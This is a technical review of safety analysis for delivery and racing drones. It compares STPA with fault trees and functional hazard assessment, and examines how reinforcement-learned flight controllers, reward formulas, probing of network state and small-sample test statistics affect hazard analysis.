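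STPA can also cover the people who supervise drones. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) studies one operator who approves or rejects plans that software proposes for several drones. Approving a plan is unsafe if the situation has changed by then and the plan no longer suits the mission. In one scenario, the software revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes checking one version before the next arrives. No plan gets approved, even though the software is keeping the plan up to date and the operator is checking carefully, so this problem has no obvious place in a table of component failures.

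### Does STPA find more?

Supporters of STPA often argue that it finds hazards that older methods miss. The accidents above make that plausible, since a command caused the damage in each one. But direct comparisons that would test the claim in practice are hard to find, particularly for drones.

*An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* (Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi, 2026) is one of the few studies that apply several methods to the same design, in this case a system for crewed aircraft. The system shakes the control column to warn pilots that the wings are about to lose lift, and pushes the column forward if they do not react. A functional hazard assessment produced eight failure conditions, fault trees produced 12 minimal cut sets, and STPA produced 31 unsafe control actions. Nine of the 31 were absent from the other two analyses. Most of the flaws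 that STPA found concerned timing or sequence, such as a stick pusher that acts too late because a sensor's signal keeps dropping out.

Those totals count different things, and the fault trees covered only the two most severe failure conditions, so the totals do not show that STPA is almost three times as thorough as fault trees. The same team carried out all three analyses, and its workflow places STPA last, when the analysts already know the system well. At least one of the reported discoveries is not entirely new. Nanda and colleagues say that STPA uncovered wrong sensor values without a warning to the pilot during extreme manoeuvres. Their functional hazard assessment already lists a sensor error without a warning and rates it catastrophic, so STPA added only the manoeuvre.

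Nanda and colleagues also count three combinations of faults that only the fault trees found and two items, both concerning severity, that only the functional hazard assessment supplied. On a scale they devised, with a maximum of 30, STPA scored 24, fault trees 23 and the functional hazard assessment 19. A one-point lead on such a scale is weak evidence that STPA is better than fault trees. They rated fault trees highest for numerical rigour and STPA as the most work.

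Nanda and colleagues cite two other studies that point in a similar direction. In a 2018 study by Castilho, Urbina and de Andrade, STPA identified mistimed rudder movements during crosswind take-offs that the older methods had missed. In a 2024 study of a scaled-down test aircraft, users found STPA helpful but slow to learn, and had difficulty linking its results to particular hardware and software failures. A stronger experiment would give one drone design to separate teams, each using a different method for the same number of hours, and compare the hazards they listed with the faults that later appeared in flight. The existing evidence supports the modest claim that STPA adds useful scenarios about timing and interaction to the older analyses.

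The most common objection to STPA is that it gives no probabilities. Plioutsias and colleagues reply that anyone calculating the probability of an accident in a complex system has to leave out important causes that are not random or for which no data exist. The December crashes support their view for software. Flight hours on the old software could not have predicted how the new version would behave, and once Amazon had installed it, two drones shut down within four minutes. The objection is much stronger for sensors. STPA can show that a second sensor is necessary, but not whether two out of three is good enough for 6,000 flights a day.

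The length of the results is another drawback. Johnson and colleagues produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions from a deliberately simplified model with only a few controllers. Engineers have to prioritize the results themselves, as Elizebeth and colleagues did. Long lists are also hard to maintain, because a change to the software can invalidate many entries. Still, a shorter list is little improvement if it omits the landing logic.

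STPA also depends heavily on the analyst, despite its orderly steps. The four types of unsafe control action may be complete, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts in which each action would be unsafe. Plioutsias and colleagues acknowledge that finding the causes relies on the analysts' judgement and knowledge, and they invite authorities and manufacturers to add any causes they missed. Banik and colleagues' missing scenario shows why such additions are needed. Fault trees and failure tables have the same weakness, because analysts have to think of each event before they can include it. STPA gives analysts better prompts for considering commands and feedback, but they still need practical experience, such as knowing how lidar performs in rain.

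### Using the methods together

Nanda and colleagues recommend combining the methods, using a functional hazard assessment to rank the failure conditions by severity, fault trees to calculate the likelihood of the worst ones, and STPA to examine the commands. The last step is to link each unsafe control action to the corresponding failure condition and cut set. They keep all this in one computer model and report that doing so cut the time spent matching hazards to requirements by 30 per cent over three rounds of testing. This result comes from one team working on one system, but dividing the work among the methods in this way makes sense.

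For a drone's landing detection, for example, an analyst could use STPA to identify "stop the motors in the air" as an unsafe control action, then make it the top event of a fault tree. The basic events would come from failure tables for the sensors, such as a lidar that reads too low or a switch that ice keeps pressed in. The tree would also need a branch for rain, with the rate calculated above of 2.8 false landings in 10,000 flights.

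Now suppose the designer adds a condition: the motors may stop only if the barometer puts the drone within 15 metres of the landing pad's height. If the barometer gives the wrong answer once in 1,000 flights, independently of the rain, the chance of a false landing becomes

$$2.8\times10^{-4}\times10^{-3}=2.8\times10^{-7}$$

With 6,000 flights a day, that is one every 20 months or so, instead of 12 a week. The calculation depends on the assumption of independence, so somebody has to check that rain cannot block the barometer's pressure port. An error in the other direction would leave about six drones a day on the ground with their motors running. In STPA, this is a missing command, and the response depends on its severity rating. An operator could stop the motors by remote control at a fenced depot, but the drone would need another safeguard in a garden with children nearby.

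The links between the analyses are particularly useful when the software changes. If the entry for "stop the motors" refers to the lidar's sensitivity setting, an engineer who changes that setting can see which scenarios to test again before the next flight. The tests should include spray and dust in front of the lidar while the drone hangs from a crane, so that the drone doesn't fall if the software wrongly detects a landing and stops the propellers.

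## What happens to the three subsystems when the controller is learned

An engineer who changes a lidar's sensitivity on a conventional drone can look up which loss scenarios depend on it. Few settings in a learned controller are as easy to trace, because the controller is a neural network, a function whose hundreds or even millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, are trained together. Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that fault trees and failure tables rely on modules with separate jobs, which a network that maps observations straight to actions does not have. How much this matters depends on how much of the control chain the network replaces.

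### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. At each step the network receives an observation, such as the drone's attitude and velocity, and outputs an action, such as four motor commands. A simulator calculates how the drone moves and returns a reward, a number from a formula that the designers have written. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network produces high-scoring actions more often. Engineers call the resulting controller a policy, and the best policy is

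$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

This is the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards $r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained quadcopters to fly to a point and stay there. Their reward amounts to

$$r = 1.5 - d - 0.2\,h - \Delta a - 100\,c$$

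Here $d$ is the distance from the target in metres, $h$ a measure of heading error and $\Delta a$ the change in the motor commands since the last step. The last term subtracts 100 points if the drone strays too far, flies too fast or spins too fast. The formula has no terms for obstacles, people or the battery, so training does not reward the network for taking account of them.

The discount factor can also make a learned controller neglect distant consequences. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) used a factor of 0.997 for a racing drone that acts 90 times a second. A reward one second away then counts for 76 per cent of its value, one ten seconds away for 7 per cent, and one a minute away for less than a millionth. That suits a race, but a delivery drone trained this way would have practically no incentive to save charge for the flight home, so other software would have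 to make sure it kept enough.

Training usually takes place in simulation because an untrained network crashes constantly. SkyDreamer needed 17 million steps, or about 52 hours of simulated flight. No simulator matches a real drone exactly, so designers vary the simulated conditions at random, a technique called domain randomisation. Verraest and colleagues varied the maximum motor speed by 20 per cent either way, most other properties of the drone by 30 per cent, and the camera's upward tilt between 45 and 55 degrees. A hazard analyst should ask for these ranges early, because training does not cover conditions outside them.

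### A network in place of the attitude loop

In *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025), Liu, Vale and colleagues used a neural network to replace only the part of ArduPilot that holds a quadcopter at the commanded tilt. ArduPilot still controls height and supplies the target angles. The network receives the drone's three angles, its three rotation rates and the three errors from the target. It outputs three numbers, for roll, pitch and yaw, which the software converts into thrust adjustments for the rotors. The network has only 697 parameters and runs about 400 times a second on an ordinary flight controller.

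In one test, Liu and colleagues switched off the rotors in flight, let the drone fall for one to three seconds and then handed control to the network. The drone recovered in all 13 trials, including some that began in fast tumbles, but 13 successes are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 25 per cent.

In ordinary flight, the network smoothly followed tilt commands of up to 10 degrees, the range it had trained on, but responded more conservatively to larger ones. The position controller commanded tilts of up to about 30 degrees. This mismatch could cause obstacle avoidance to fail. If the drone leaned only 10 degrees instead of the 27 in the earlier braking example, its stopping distance from 10 metres per second would grow from 13 metres to 32. An avoidance test with the original attitude controller would not reveal the problem.

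The analyst can still log most of the usual signals, including the target attitude, the actual attitude and the network's outputs, and a specification can still state how quickly an error must shrink. However, the rotation-rate target that used to pass between the attitude and rate loops disappears. The phase-margin calculation no longer applies directly because the network is not a linear controller, but a tester can add delay in small steps until the drone oscillates.

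The design also adds two things to analyse. One is a setting that makes the network favour smooth tracking or forceful recovery. Choosing smooth tracking for a tumbling drone could be an unsafe control action. The other is a small second network that estimates properties such as thrust from recent flight data. It runs only four times a second to save computation, on the assumption that conditions change slowly. But conditions change at once when a drone drops a parcel, and the attitude network could issue 100 commands before the next estimate arrives.

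### A network that chooses the path

A network can also operate higher in the control chain. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) trained one as the position loop of a small Crazyflie drone, kept the drone's own attitude controller and added a mechanism that replaces unsafe commands in flight. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) went further and used a network for both navigation and obstacle avoidance.

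Their drone was a DJI M300, a commercial quadcopter that weighed over 7 kilograms with its added equipment. Twelve times a second, the network receives a depth image from a stereo camera, the drone's rotation rates, and the direction and distance to the goal. It outputs a forward speed, a vertical speed and a turning rate, which DJI's autopilot carries out. The network was trained entirely in simulation, on a drone that weighed 0.75 kilograms. The real drone then flew between pillars in a field and a courtyard at up to 3 metres per second, and succeeded in all 24 trials.

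A trial counted as a success if the drone stopped within 1 metre of the goal according to its own position estimate. In 18 trials that estimate came from the camera and inertial sensors, and it drifted by up to 3 metres. The average distance from the goal, measured by tape, was 2.27 metres in those trials and 0.81 metres in the six trials with satellite positioning. Losing position therefore means the same in this design as it does with separate subsystems. The drift changed where the drone stopped but not where it detected the pillars, because the network finds obstacles in the depth image and does not place them on a stored map.

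Every command to the autopilot is a velocity, so an analyst can cap it, check it against a geofence and log it. The autopilot's inner loops are unchanged. But the network goes from image to velocity without intermediate steps such as a list of detected obstacles or a planned path. If this drone hit a cable, the log would not show whether the network had missed the cable or had responded to it and passed too close. An engineer would need to know which, because a better camera might fix a missed detection but not a bad choice of path.

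### From sensor to motor

An end-to-end network removes more of the intermediate signals. Researchers showed some years ago that such a network can fly a drone. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes an early one that levelled a quadcopter after someone threw it upside down at 5 metres per second.

*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight mode in which one network replaces PX4's position, velocity, attitude and rate loops and its mixer, but not its state estimator. A 1.2-kilogram quadcopter, tracked by cameras in the room, flew a square much as it had in simulation. The motor commands matched the simulation less well, which a test that measured only the flight path would have missed. Hegre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to wrong assumptions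 about how quickly the motors respond.

PX4's *NeuralControl (UORB message)* lists 15 inputs (position error, attitude, velocity and rotation rate), four outputs and two computing times that the mode can record. PX4 saves these only if the operator has switched on debug logging. The old chain's targets for velocity, tilt, rotation rate and torque no longer exist. The loss of the tilt target is the most serious because that target marked the boundary between navigation and stability control. If the drone flips over, investigators cannot tell from the log which part of a motor command moved the drone sideways and which part kept it level, because the network computes a single number for both.

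Installing the network can itself create a hazard. If developers forget to stop the original module from publishing the commands that the network replaces, as PX4 instructs, two controllers may send conflicting commands to the same motors. As a safeguard, the mode lets the pilot return to the classical controllers in flight. Hegre and colleagues used those controllers for take-off and landing.

Eschmann and colleagues' network also adapts to the drone it is flying. They trained 1,000 networks, each on a different simulated quadcopter, and then trained one small network to imitate them all. The small network has a memory of 16 numbers that changes as the drone responds to its commands. Without retraining, it flew ten real quadcopters weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. It coped with mismatched propellers and recovered after a blow from below tilted a drone past 90 degrees.

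SkyDreamer replaces the state estimator as well. A separate network first marks which pixels in the camera image belong to the racing gates. SkyDreamer combines this mask with rotation rates, motor speeds and the planned gate positions, and outputs four motor commands. In 15 flights on small indoor tracks, it completed all 75 laps without crashing. On a larger track, it reached 21 metres per second and finished five of six flights. The other flight crashed, probably because the drone's camera was mounted at an angle outside the training range. A calibration had measured that angle before the flight, so checking it against the training range could have prevented the drone from taking off.

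### Which loss scenarios carry over

The table applies the earlier loss scenarios to the three designs and adds three that come with learning.

| Loss scenario | Attitude network | Path network | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost position | Unchanged, since the network does not use position | Keeps its meaning: the drone stops in the wrong place | Can merge with motor faults, because the network may infer thrust from velocity |
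| Late avoidance | Keeps its meaning, but a weak tilt response can now cause it | A missed detection and a bad decision merge | Slow tilting and weak motors merge with them too |
| Saturated motors | Largely unchanged, since the software still shares out the thrust | Unchanged, since the autopilot handles it | No written rule ranks tilt, thrust and yaw |
| Reward trades clearance for speed | Does not arise, but the reward can trade accuracy for smoothness | New | New |
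| Conditions absent from training | New: tilt commands above 10 degrees | New: unfamiliar obstacles | New: a camera at the wrong angle |
| Retraining | Changes the attitude response | Changes route-following and avoidance together | Changes every function at once |

Eschmann and colleagues' network is an example of merged subsystems. It appears to infer how strongly a drone responds to its motors from changes in velocity. Some drones whose velocity readings arrived late bobbed slowly up and down, and adding a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation reproduced the bobbing. In a conventional drone, an incorrect velocity reading from the satellite receiver mainly sends the drone the wrong way. With this network, it could also make the thrust estimate wrong, so an engineer investigating an oscillation would have to check the satellite receiver as well as the motors.

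Training can also teach a controller to saturate the motors. In early simulations, SkyDreamer's policies often switched the motors fully on or fully off. This can be the fastest way around a simulated track, but it overheats real motors or burns them out, and the reward did not include heat. Verraest and colleagues solved the problem by penalising abrupt changes in the commands. It is harder to find out whether a drone flown by an end-to-end network will lose height, heading or balance first when thrust runs short. A tester would have to lower the available thrust and observe what happens.

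Rewards create their own conflicts between safety and speed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) describes passing gates and avoiding obstacles as conflicting tasks that the reward has to balance. Dutta and colleagues publish their reward weights, so the trade-off between speed and clearance can be calculated. At the start of a flight, each extra step lowers the reward by 0.001 points. Flying a step 1.5 metres from an obstacle instead of 3 lowers it by about 0.00017. One extra step therefore reduces the reward about as much as flying six steps at half the clearance.

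The network earns 2 points for reaching the goal, 0.08 for a crash and −1 for running out of time, so a drone that cannot find a way through scores higher by hitting a pillar than by waiting. Even if the 0.08 is a misprint for −0.08, the penalty for a crash would be much smaller than the penalty for running out of time. Of 1,000 simulated flights at 6 metres per second, 110 ended in a crash, defined as coming within 1.25 metres of an obstacle, and one ran out of time. That fits the incentive, but Dutta and colleagues suggest instead that the network has too little memory to back out of a dead end. At 3 metres per second, only 10 of 1,000 flights crashed.

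*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) similarly found that success dropped noticeably above 8 metres per second among the densest obstacles. A lower speed limit is therefore an easy safeguard for a network that sets its own clearance from obstacles.

Unfamiliar obstacles also reduce success. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained only among stationary obstacles. The policy avoided an obstacle moving at half a metre per second in all ten real flights, but succeeded in only 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles. The drone in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) completed five of five flights in one arena but four of six in another, and had more trouble with plants, screens and block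 towers than with poles. Obstacle size also matters. In *CMRL* (2026), an earlier policy succeeded in 30 per cent of flights among tiny obstacles and the new one in 77 per cent, which is still far too low for flying near garden cables.

A learned controller can still work outside its training range. On one SkyDreamer flight, a draining battery cut the maximum motor speed from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, well below the lowest value in training, yet the drone adjusted its path and finished. An analyst can therefore use the list of training conditions to choose what to test, but not to predict which conditions will make the drone fail.

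Nothing in the older accidents closely resembles retraining. Amazon's faulty update of December 2024 changed a height reading, which an engineer could in principle have traced to the landing logic. If a designer retrains an end-to-end network to brake earlier, the new weights may also change how the drone hovers or handles a gust, so the team has to repeat all its tests. Retraining Dutta and colleagues' network, by contrast, would not change DJI's stability control, so earlier stability tests would stay valid as long as the new velocity commands were no more abrupt than those already tested.

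### Looking for the process model inside a network

STPA distinguishes a controller with a wrong process model, such as an overestimated height, from one with a flawed control algorithm. On a conventional drone, an engineer can tell the two apart by comparing the logged estimate with the drone's true state.

How much a network blurs this distinction depends on its inputs. Hegre and colleagues' network receives position, velocity and attitude from PX4's estimator, so that part of the process model stays outside the network and is easy to log. But the network's weights also encode assumptions about the drone's mass and motors, which an engineer cannot read directly the way they can read a gain. Eschmann and colleagues' network keeps some of its assumptions in the 16 numbers of its memory, which change during the flight. In SkyDreamer, even the drone's position exists only in the network's internal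 state. One part of SkyDreamer updates that state and another turns it into motor commands, which preserves some separation, but the state is a list of unlabelled numbers.

Researchers can try to recover the labels by probing. They record the network's internal numbers during flights for which they know the right answer, then fit a simple formula that predicts the answer from those numbers. Eschmann and colleagues did this for the ratio of a drone's maximum thrust to its weight, using 100 new simulated flights for each of their 1,000 quadcopters. A weighted sum of the numbers in the network's memory explained 95 per cent of the variation in the ratio, with a typical error of about 0.2. This is good evidence that the memory contains the ratio, although nobody had trained the network to calculate it. That error is still too large for some safety decisions, because the formula could not reliably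 distinguish a nearly overloaded drone with a ratio of 1.1 from one with a ratio of 1.3.

Verraest and colleagues built the probe into training. Part of SkyDreamer learns to decode the internal state into the drone's position, velocity and other properties. In simulation, the decoded position was typically accurate to 10 to 15 centimetres and the velocity to half a metre per second. In real flights, the decoded position stayed close to motion-capture measurements, and the decoded maximum motor speed fell with the measured one as the battery drained. Decoding also helps engineers find faults, because they can replay a recorded flight through a corrected version and compare the estimates without flying again.

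SkyDreamer's software also uses the decoded position during flight to decide when the drone has passed a gate and should head for the next one. On one flight, which Verraest and colleagues left out of their 15, the decoded position never crossed the threshold for passing a gate, and they had to abort. They fixed this by moving the threshold 15 centimetres. An analyst would recognise this as an old navigation scenario in which the software never counts a waypoint as reached.

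Probing still has serious limits. SkyDreamer could not recover the drone's drag, and some other estimates drifted during long flights. The drift was worse after some training runs than others, yet the drone flew about equally well. This suggests that the part issuing the commands does not always depend on the probed values, so a monitor watching them could raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. A stronger test would alter the internal state until the probe showed a weaker motor, then check whether the motor commands changed accordingly. Even this test would cover only the quantities that someone had chosen to probe.

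### STPA for learned components

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learning-enabled or autonomous systems. Twenty-nine modelled only the system in operation, although the causes of a network's errors often lie in its training. None examined the network's internal workings. Cars were the most common subject, and the only drone study was by the same three researchers as the 2017 analysis of operator commands.

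To fill these gaps, Qi and colleagues propose an extension called DeepSTPA. It adds the stages of development to the control structure, from preparing the training environment to testing the result, and treats the developer as a controller who can also give unsafe commands. It also divides the network into layers. They apply it to a car's emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. The unsafe control actions they identify include an incomplete reward, wrong training settings and a layer that discards too much detail from its input.

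Treating the developer as a controller works well for drones. For example, the analysis can list "the developer provides a reward in which a crash scores higher than a timeout". This describes Dutta and colleagues' published reward, and an engineer can check for it before training starts. The analysis might also list "the developer does not train the network on tilts above 10 degrees, although the position controller can command 30", which leads to a requirement that training cover every command the rest of the drone can give.

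The division into layers is less convincing. A layer that discards detail is a possible cause of an unsafe command, not a command given in a particular context, so under Leveson and Thomas's rules it belongs in a loss scenario. The resulting requirements, such as training on more varied data or balancing exploration against known good actions, are sensible but don't include a threshold that a tester could check. Qi and colleagues rate their method as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but also slower and more difficult. They do not support the claim of comprehensiveness with a count of hazards found by independent teams. RL-STPA instead divides the mission into phases and treats the network as a black box.

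### Separate modules or one network

The main safety argument for modules is that they limit how much of the system an analyst has to examine. A module has a defined input and output, so engineers can test it alone, replace it without retraining everything else and often tell from the log which part went wrong. Modules also make a learned component easier to reuse. Dutta and colleagues' network could fly a drone ten times heavier than the drone model used in training, largely because the network outputs velocity commands and an autopilot tuned for the heavier drone controls the motors.

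Supporters of end-to-end training argue that modules limit what a drone can do. Verraest and colleagues point out that conventional racing systems depend on precisely calibrated cameras and hand-tuned filters, and that optimising each part separately limits the performance of the whole system. Dutta and colleagues add that many classical modules, once connected, perform worse because of one another's errors and delays.

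An end-to-end network may also be safer because it can learn how parts of the system depend on each other without anyone having to specify those dependencies. Several of the accidents described earlier happened because one part of the software relied on something that another part had got wrong. A conventional planner with a fixed braking rate will keep using that rate as the battery runs down. SkyDreamer, by contrast, was trained with motors of varying strength and adjusted its path when they weakened.

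So far, though, most of the evidence for this comes from racing and laboratory flights. SkyDreamer is given the track layout in advance and does not have to avoid people or cables. With one type of gate, the team had to cover part of the room that the gate-marking network kept mistaking for a gate. They could diagnose this because the network's mask is a separate signal that a person can inspect, so even this end-to-end system benefited from a boundary between modules.

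Fast flight does not always require giving up the other boundaries either. At a championship in 2025, an autonomous drone beat human world-champion pilots with a network that issued motor commands but received the drone's position and attitude from a separate estimator. A delivery drone has little use for 6 g turns, so it would be reasonable to keep the velocity and tilt commands as well, and remove one only if flight tests show a safety benefit that outweighs the loss of that signal.

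## Analysing a learned controller by mission phase: the RL-STPA drone study

An end-to-end network gives the analyst no velocity or tilt target to examine, but the flight can still be divided into mission phases: takeoff, passing obstacles and landing. RL-STPA, which Senczyszyn and colleagues published in April 2026, bases its hazard analysis on these phases instead of subsystems. The analyst tests the network phase by phase, adds wind and other disturbances, decides which failures count as unsafe control actions, and uses the results to improve training.

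### The drone and its limits

The case study, funded by the US Army, simulates the forest delivery drone used earlier to illustrate losses and hazards. The drone must fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 25 centimetres from obstacles, and deliver within half a metre of the target. Breaching the 25-centimetre limit is the first hazard on the study's list.

One network flies the drone for the whole mission, using lidar to measure the distance to obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained it for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. A landing hundreds of steps away therefore has little effect on how the network learns to fly during take-off,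 which is a good reason to test the landing separately.

### From phases to retraining

RL-STPA starts with losses and hazards, as ordinary STPA does. Because a single network has no inner controllers to draw in a control structure, the analyst instead divides the mission into subtasks, using the order of events and knowledge of drones. The subtasks in the study are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The analyst treats each subtask as a control action and can ask, for example, when obstacle avoidance is missing, unnecessary, late or too weak.

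The evidence comes from perturbation tests, in which the drone repeats a phase under added disturbances. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides from the previous September, lists four groups of disturbance: hidden information, noise in the sensors and actions, changes in the environment, and delayed inputs. The published results cover only the obstacle avoidance phase and only two environmental changes, wind and tree layout.

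In each run, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a target at the same distance on the other side. The analyst records 20 flights in calm air, repeats them with a disturbance, and compares the paths. The analyst uses the failures to identify unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, then writes requirements. These may limit where the drone can fly or change how the network is trained, for example through a new reward or extra training stages. The cycle repeats until the controller meets the requirements.

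### Results in wind and among trees

The last column of the table, which is not from the study, gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| Condition | Successful runs out of 20 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 19 | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 11 | 55% | 32–77% |
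| One tree, 18 m/s | 8 | 40% | 19–64% |
| Three trees, no wind | 18 | 90% | 68–99% |

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for testing learned controllers because they remain valid for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 per cent. The lower end is the true rate at which a result this good or better would have a 2.5 per cent chance, and the upper end is the true rate at which a result this bad or worse would have that chance.

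The drop between 4.5 and 9 metres per second is real. If the true success rate were the same at both speeds, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one comparison in 100. The other differences are much less certain. The two failures with three trees, against none with one, could easily be chance, although the drone also came too close several times with three trees. The difference between 55 and 40 per cent could be chance too. *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of robot learning, calculates that telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials per controller. By a similar calculation, telling 40 from 55 per cent would take about 170 runs at each wind speed.

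A wind of 18 metres per second also exceeds the drone's speed limit of 15 metres per second. If that limit applies to speed through the air, the drone cannot make progress straight into the wind, however well it is trained. Such failures call for a wind limit, whereas better training might eliminate failures at 9 metres per second, but the success rates alone do not distinguish between the two kinds.

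### Four unsafe control actions

Senczyszyn and colleagues list one unsafe control action of each type for obstacle avoidance:

1. The network does not avoid an obstacle that the drone is approaching.
2. The network avoids an obstacle that is not there.
3. The network starts to avoid the obstacle too late to do so safely.
4. The network does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough to keep a safe distance.

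The study attributes the failures among three trees to the fourth action. It also attributes the failures in the medium wind of 9 metres per second mainly to the fourth action, but in that wind the network sometimes reacted too strongly as well as too weakly.

The fourth entry, a command of the wrong size, is wrongly listed under "stopped too soon, applied too long". Leveson and Thomas class such a command as one that should not have been given in that form. This leaves the list without an entry for a manoeuvre that ends too soon, such as when a drone turns back towards its target before it has passed the last tree. Shrinah and Eder won a testing competition by provoking this mistake in a conventional planner. It is more likely to occur with three trees than with one.

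A loss scenario must also include the cause of the unsafe control action, and "the network did not react strongly enough" only restates what the drone did. The lidar might have missed a narrow trunk, the reward might have favoured a short path, or the wind might have pushed the drone sideways faster than it could tilt. Each of these causes needs a different remedy. According to the study, its method can link conditions to failures statistically but gives only a limited understanding of why the network acts as it does.

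*Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA (2026)*, a set of workshop slides, treats this kind of evidence with suitable caution. It describes an aircraft whose level cruise mode takes five seconds to engage. In simulation, a gust during that delay leads to a hazard, and this result is labelled, with a question mark, "the beginnings of a Loss Scenario". The analyst can complete that scenario by finding the delay in the mode's logic, but completing one for a network takes further experiments. An analyst could give the network the tree's true position instead of the lidar reading, and then repeat the run with an unusually fast motor response. If only the first change prevented the collision, the fault would probably lie in sensing.

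### The clearance penalty

To score how well the drone keeps its distance, the study uses

$$\text{penalty} = -5\times\frac{d_{thresh}-d_{lidar}}{d_{thresh}}$$

where $d_{thresh}$ is the required clearance and $d_{lidar}$ the distance that the lidar measures. A drone that passes 15 centimetres from a tree scores $-5\times(0.25-0.15)/0.25=-2$. Touching the tree scores −5, and passing at exactly 25 centimetres scores 0. The formula has to be switched off beyond that distance, because otherwise a drone 1 metre away would earn a bonus of 15 points.

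The study used the formula to measure test results, but it also responded to the poor clearance by adding a penalty to the training reward. If training used this formula at every step, one step at 5 centimetres would carry the same total penalty as four steps at 20 centimetres, 4 points. The network could then learn to pass very close as long as it passed quickly. Squaring the fraction would make the penalty for the single close step four times the total for the four more distant ones.

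Calculating the score from lidar readings also means that any noise a tester adds to the lidar gets into the score, so a run in which the drone nearly hit a tree could look safe. The score should instead use the true distance, which the simulator contains, measured from the nearest propeller tip. If the propellers reach 20 centimetres from the lidar, a reading of 25 centimetres leaves a gap of only 5 centimetres.

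### Is the controller safe near its training conditions?

The evidence does not support the study's conclusion that the controller is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, meaning obstacles that do not vary in size and winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. Setting such operating limits is still sensible, and these limits exclude the conditions in which the drone did worst.

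The drone broke the 25-centimetre limit with a single tree and no wind. The study notes that none of these close passes led to a loss, but a gust during any of them could have caused one.

GS and colleagues count a run as failed if the controller misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. In one test, a simulated car trained with PPO reached its goal in all 10,000 runs but broke the safety limit in 19.5 per cent of them. RL-STPA's "100 per cent" would also be lower under this rule, though the study does not report in how many of the 20 calm flights the drone came too close.

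Even if success is the only criterion, 20 runs are too few. According to GS and colleagues, it takes 45 runs without a failure to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that a controller fails at most 5 per cent of the time. With one failure it takes 77. The number of failure-free runs for a failure rate $p$ and an error probability $\delta$ is

$$N=\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 failure-free runs. For the 90 per cent confidence to cover five wind speeds together, the tester has to divide $\delta$ by five, which raises the requirement from 45 to 77 failure-free runs at each speed.

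*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) bases the same decision on the probability that a controller is good enough. Ten successes in 10 runs and 200 in 200 give the same success rate, but the second result is much stronger evidence for approval. The tester can approve the controller, reject it or do more runs. Suppose the requirement is a true success rate above 95 per cent, and the tester starts by treating all rates as equally likely. The 20 successes in calm air then give a 66 per cent probability that the drone meets the requirement, and the 19 successes at 4.5 metres per second give 28 per cent. In both cases, the natural decision would be to do more runs.

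The approved conditions also fit the mission poorly. Trees in a forest vary in size, so the limit on obstacles rules out the delivery the drone was designed for. Each test also involved only one tree or one cluster, while a flight through a forest passes many. If the drone gets past each tree 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets past ten trees about 60 per cent of the time.

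### How hard the wind pushes

A wind limit of 4.5 metres per second does not transfer to another drone, because the same wind disturbs a light drone much more than a heavy one. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) simulated two quadcopters flown by networks that set the motor speeds directly. A wind of 8 metres per second accelerated the 27-gram drone at about 8 metres per second squared and the 830-gram racing drone at about 0.5. Without correction, the small drone would drift through a 25-centimetre margin in a quarter of a second and the racing drone in one second.

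In turbulent wind averaging 8 metres per second, the learned controllers crashed the small drone in 36 to 58 per cent of runs. At 12 metres per second, every controller lost the small drone because its top speed was 8.3 metres per second. The racing drone crashed in at most 12 per cent of runs at that wind speed. RL-STPA's 55 per cent success at 9 metres per second therefore reflects the simulated airframe as much as the network. Reporting the acceleration caused by the wind, as well as the wind speed, would make the result more useful to others.

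Huang also flew conventional controllers in the same winds. One he had tuned for the racing drone never crashed it, while another, still tuned for the 27-gram drone, crashed it in every windy run. A similar comparison would help to interpret RL-STPA's worst results. If a well-tuned conventional controller also failed in 60 per cent of runs at 18 metres per second, the problem would probably be the drone itself, whereas success would point to the network.

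### After retraining

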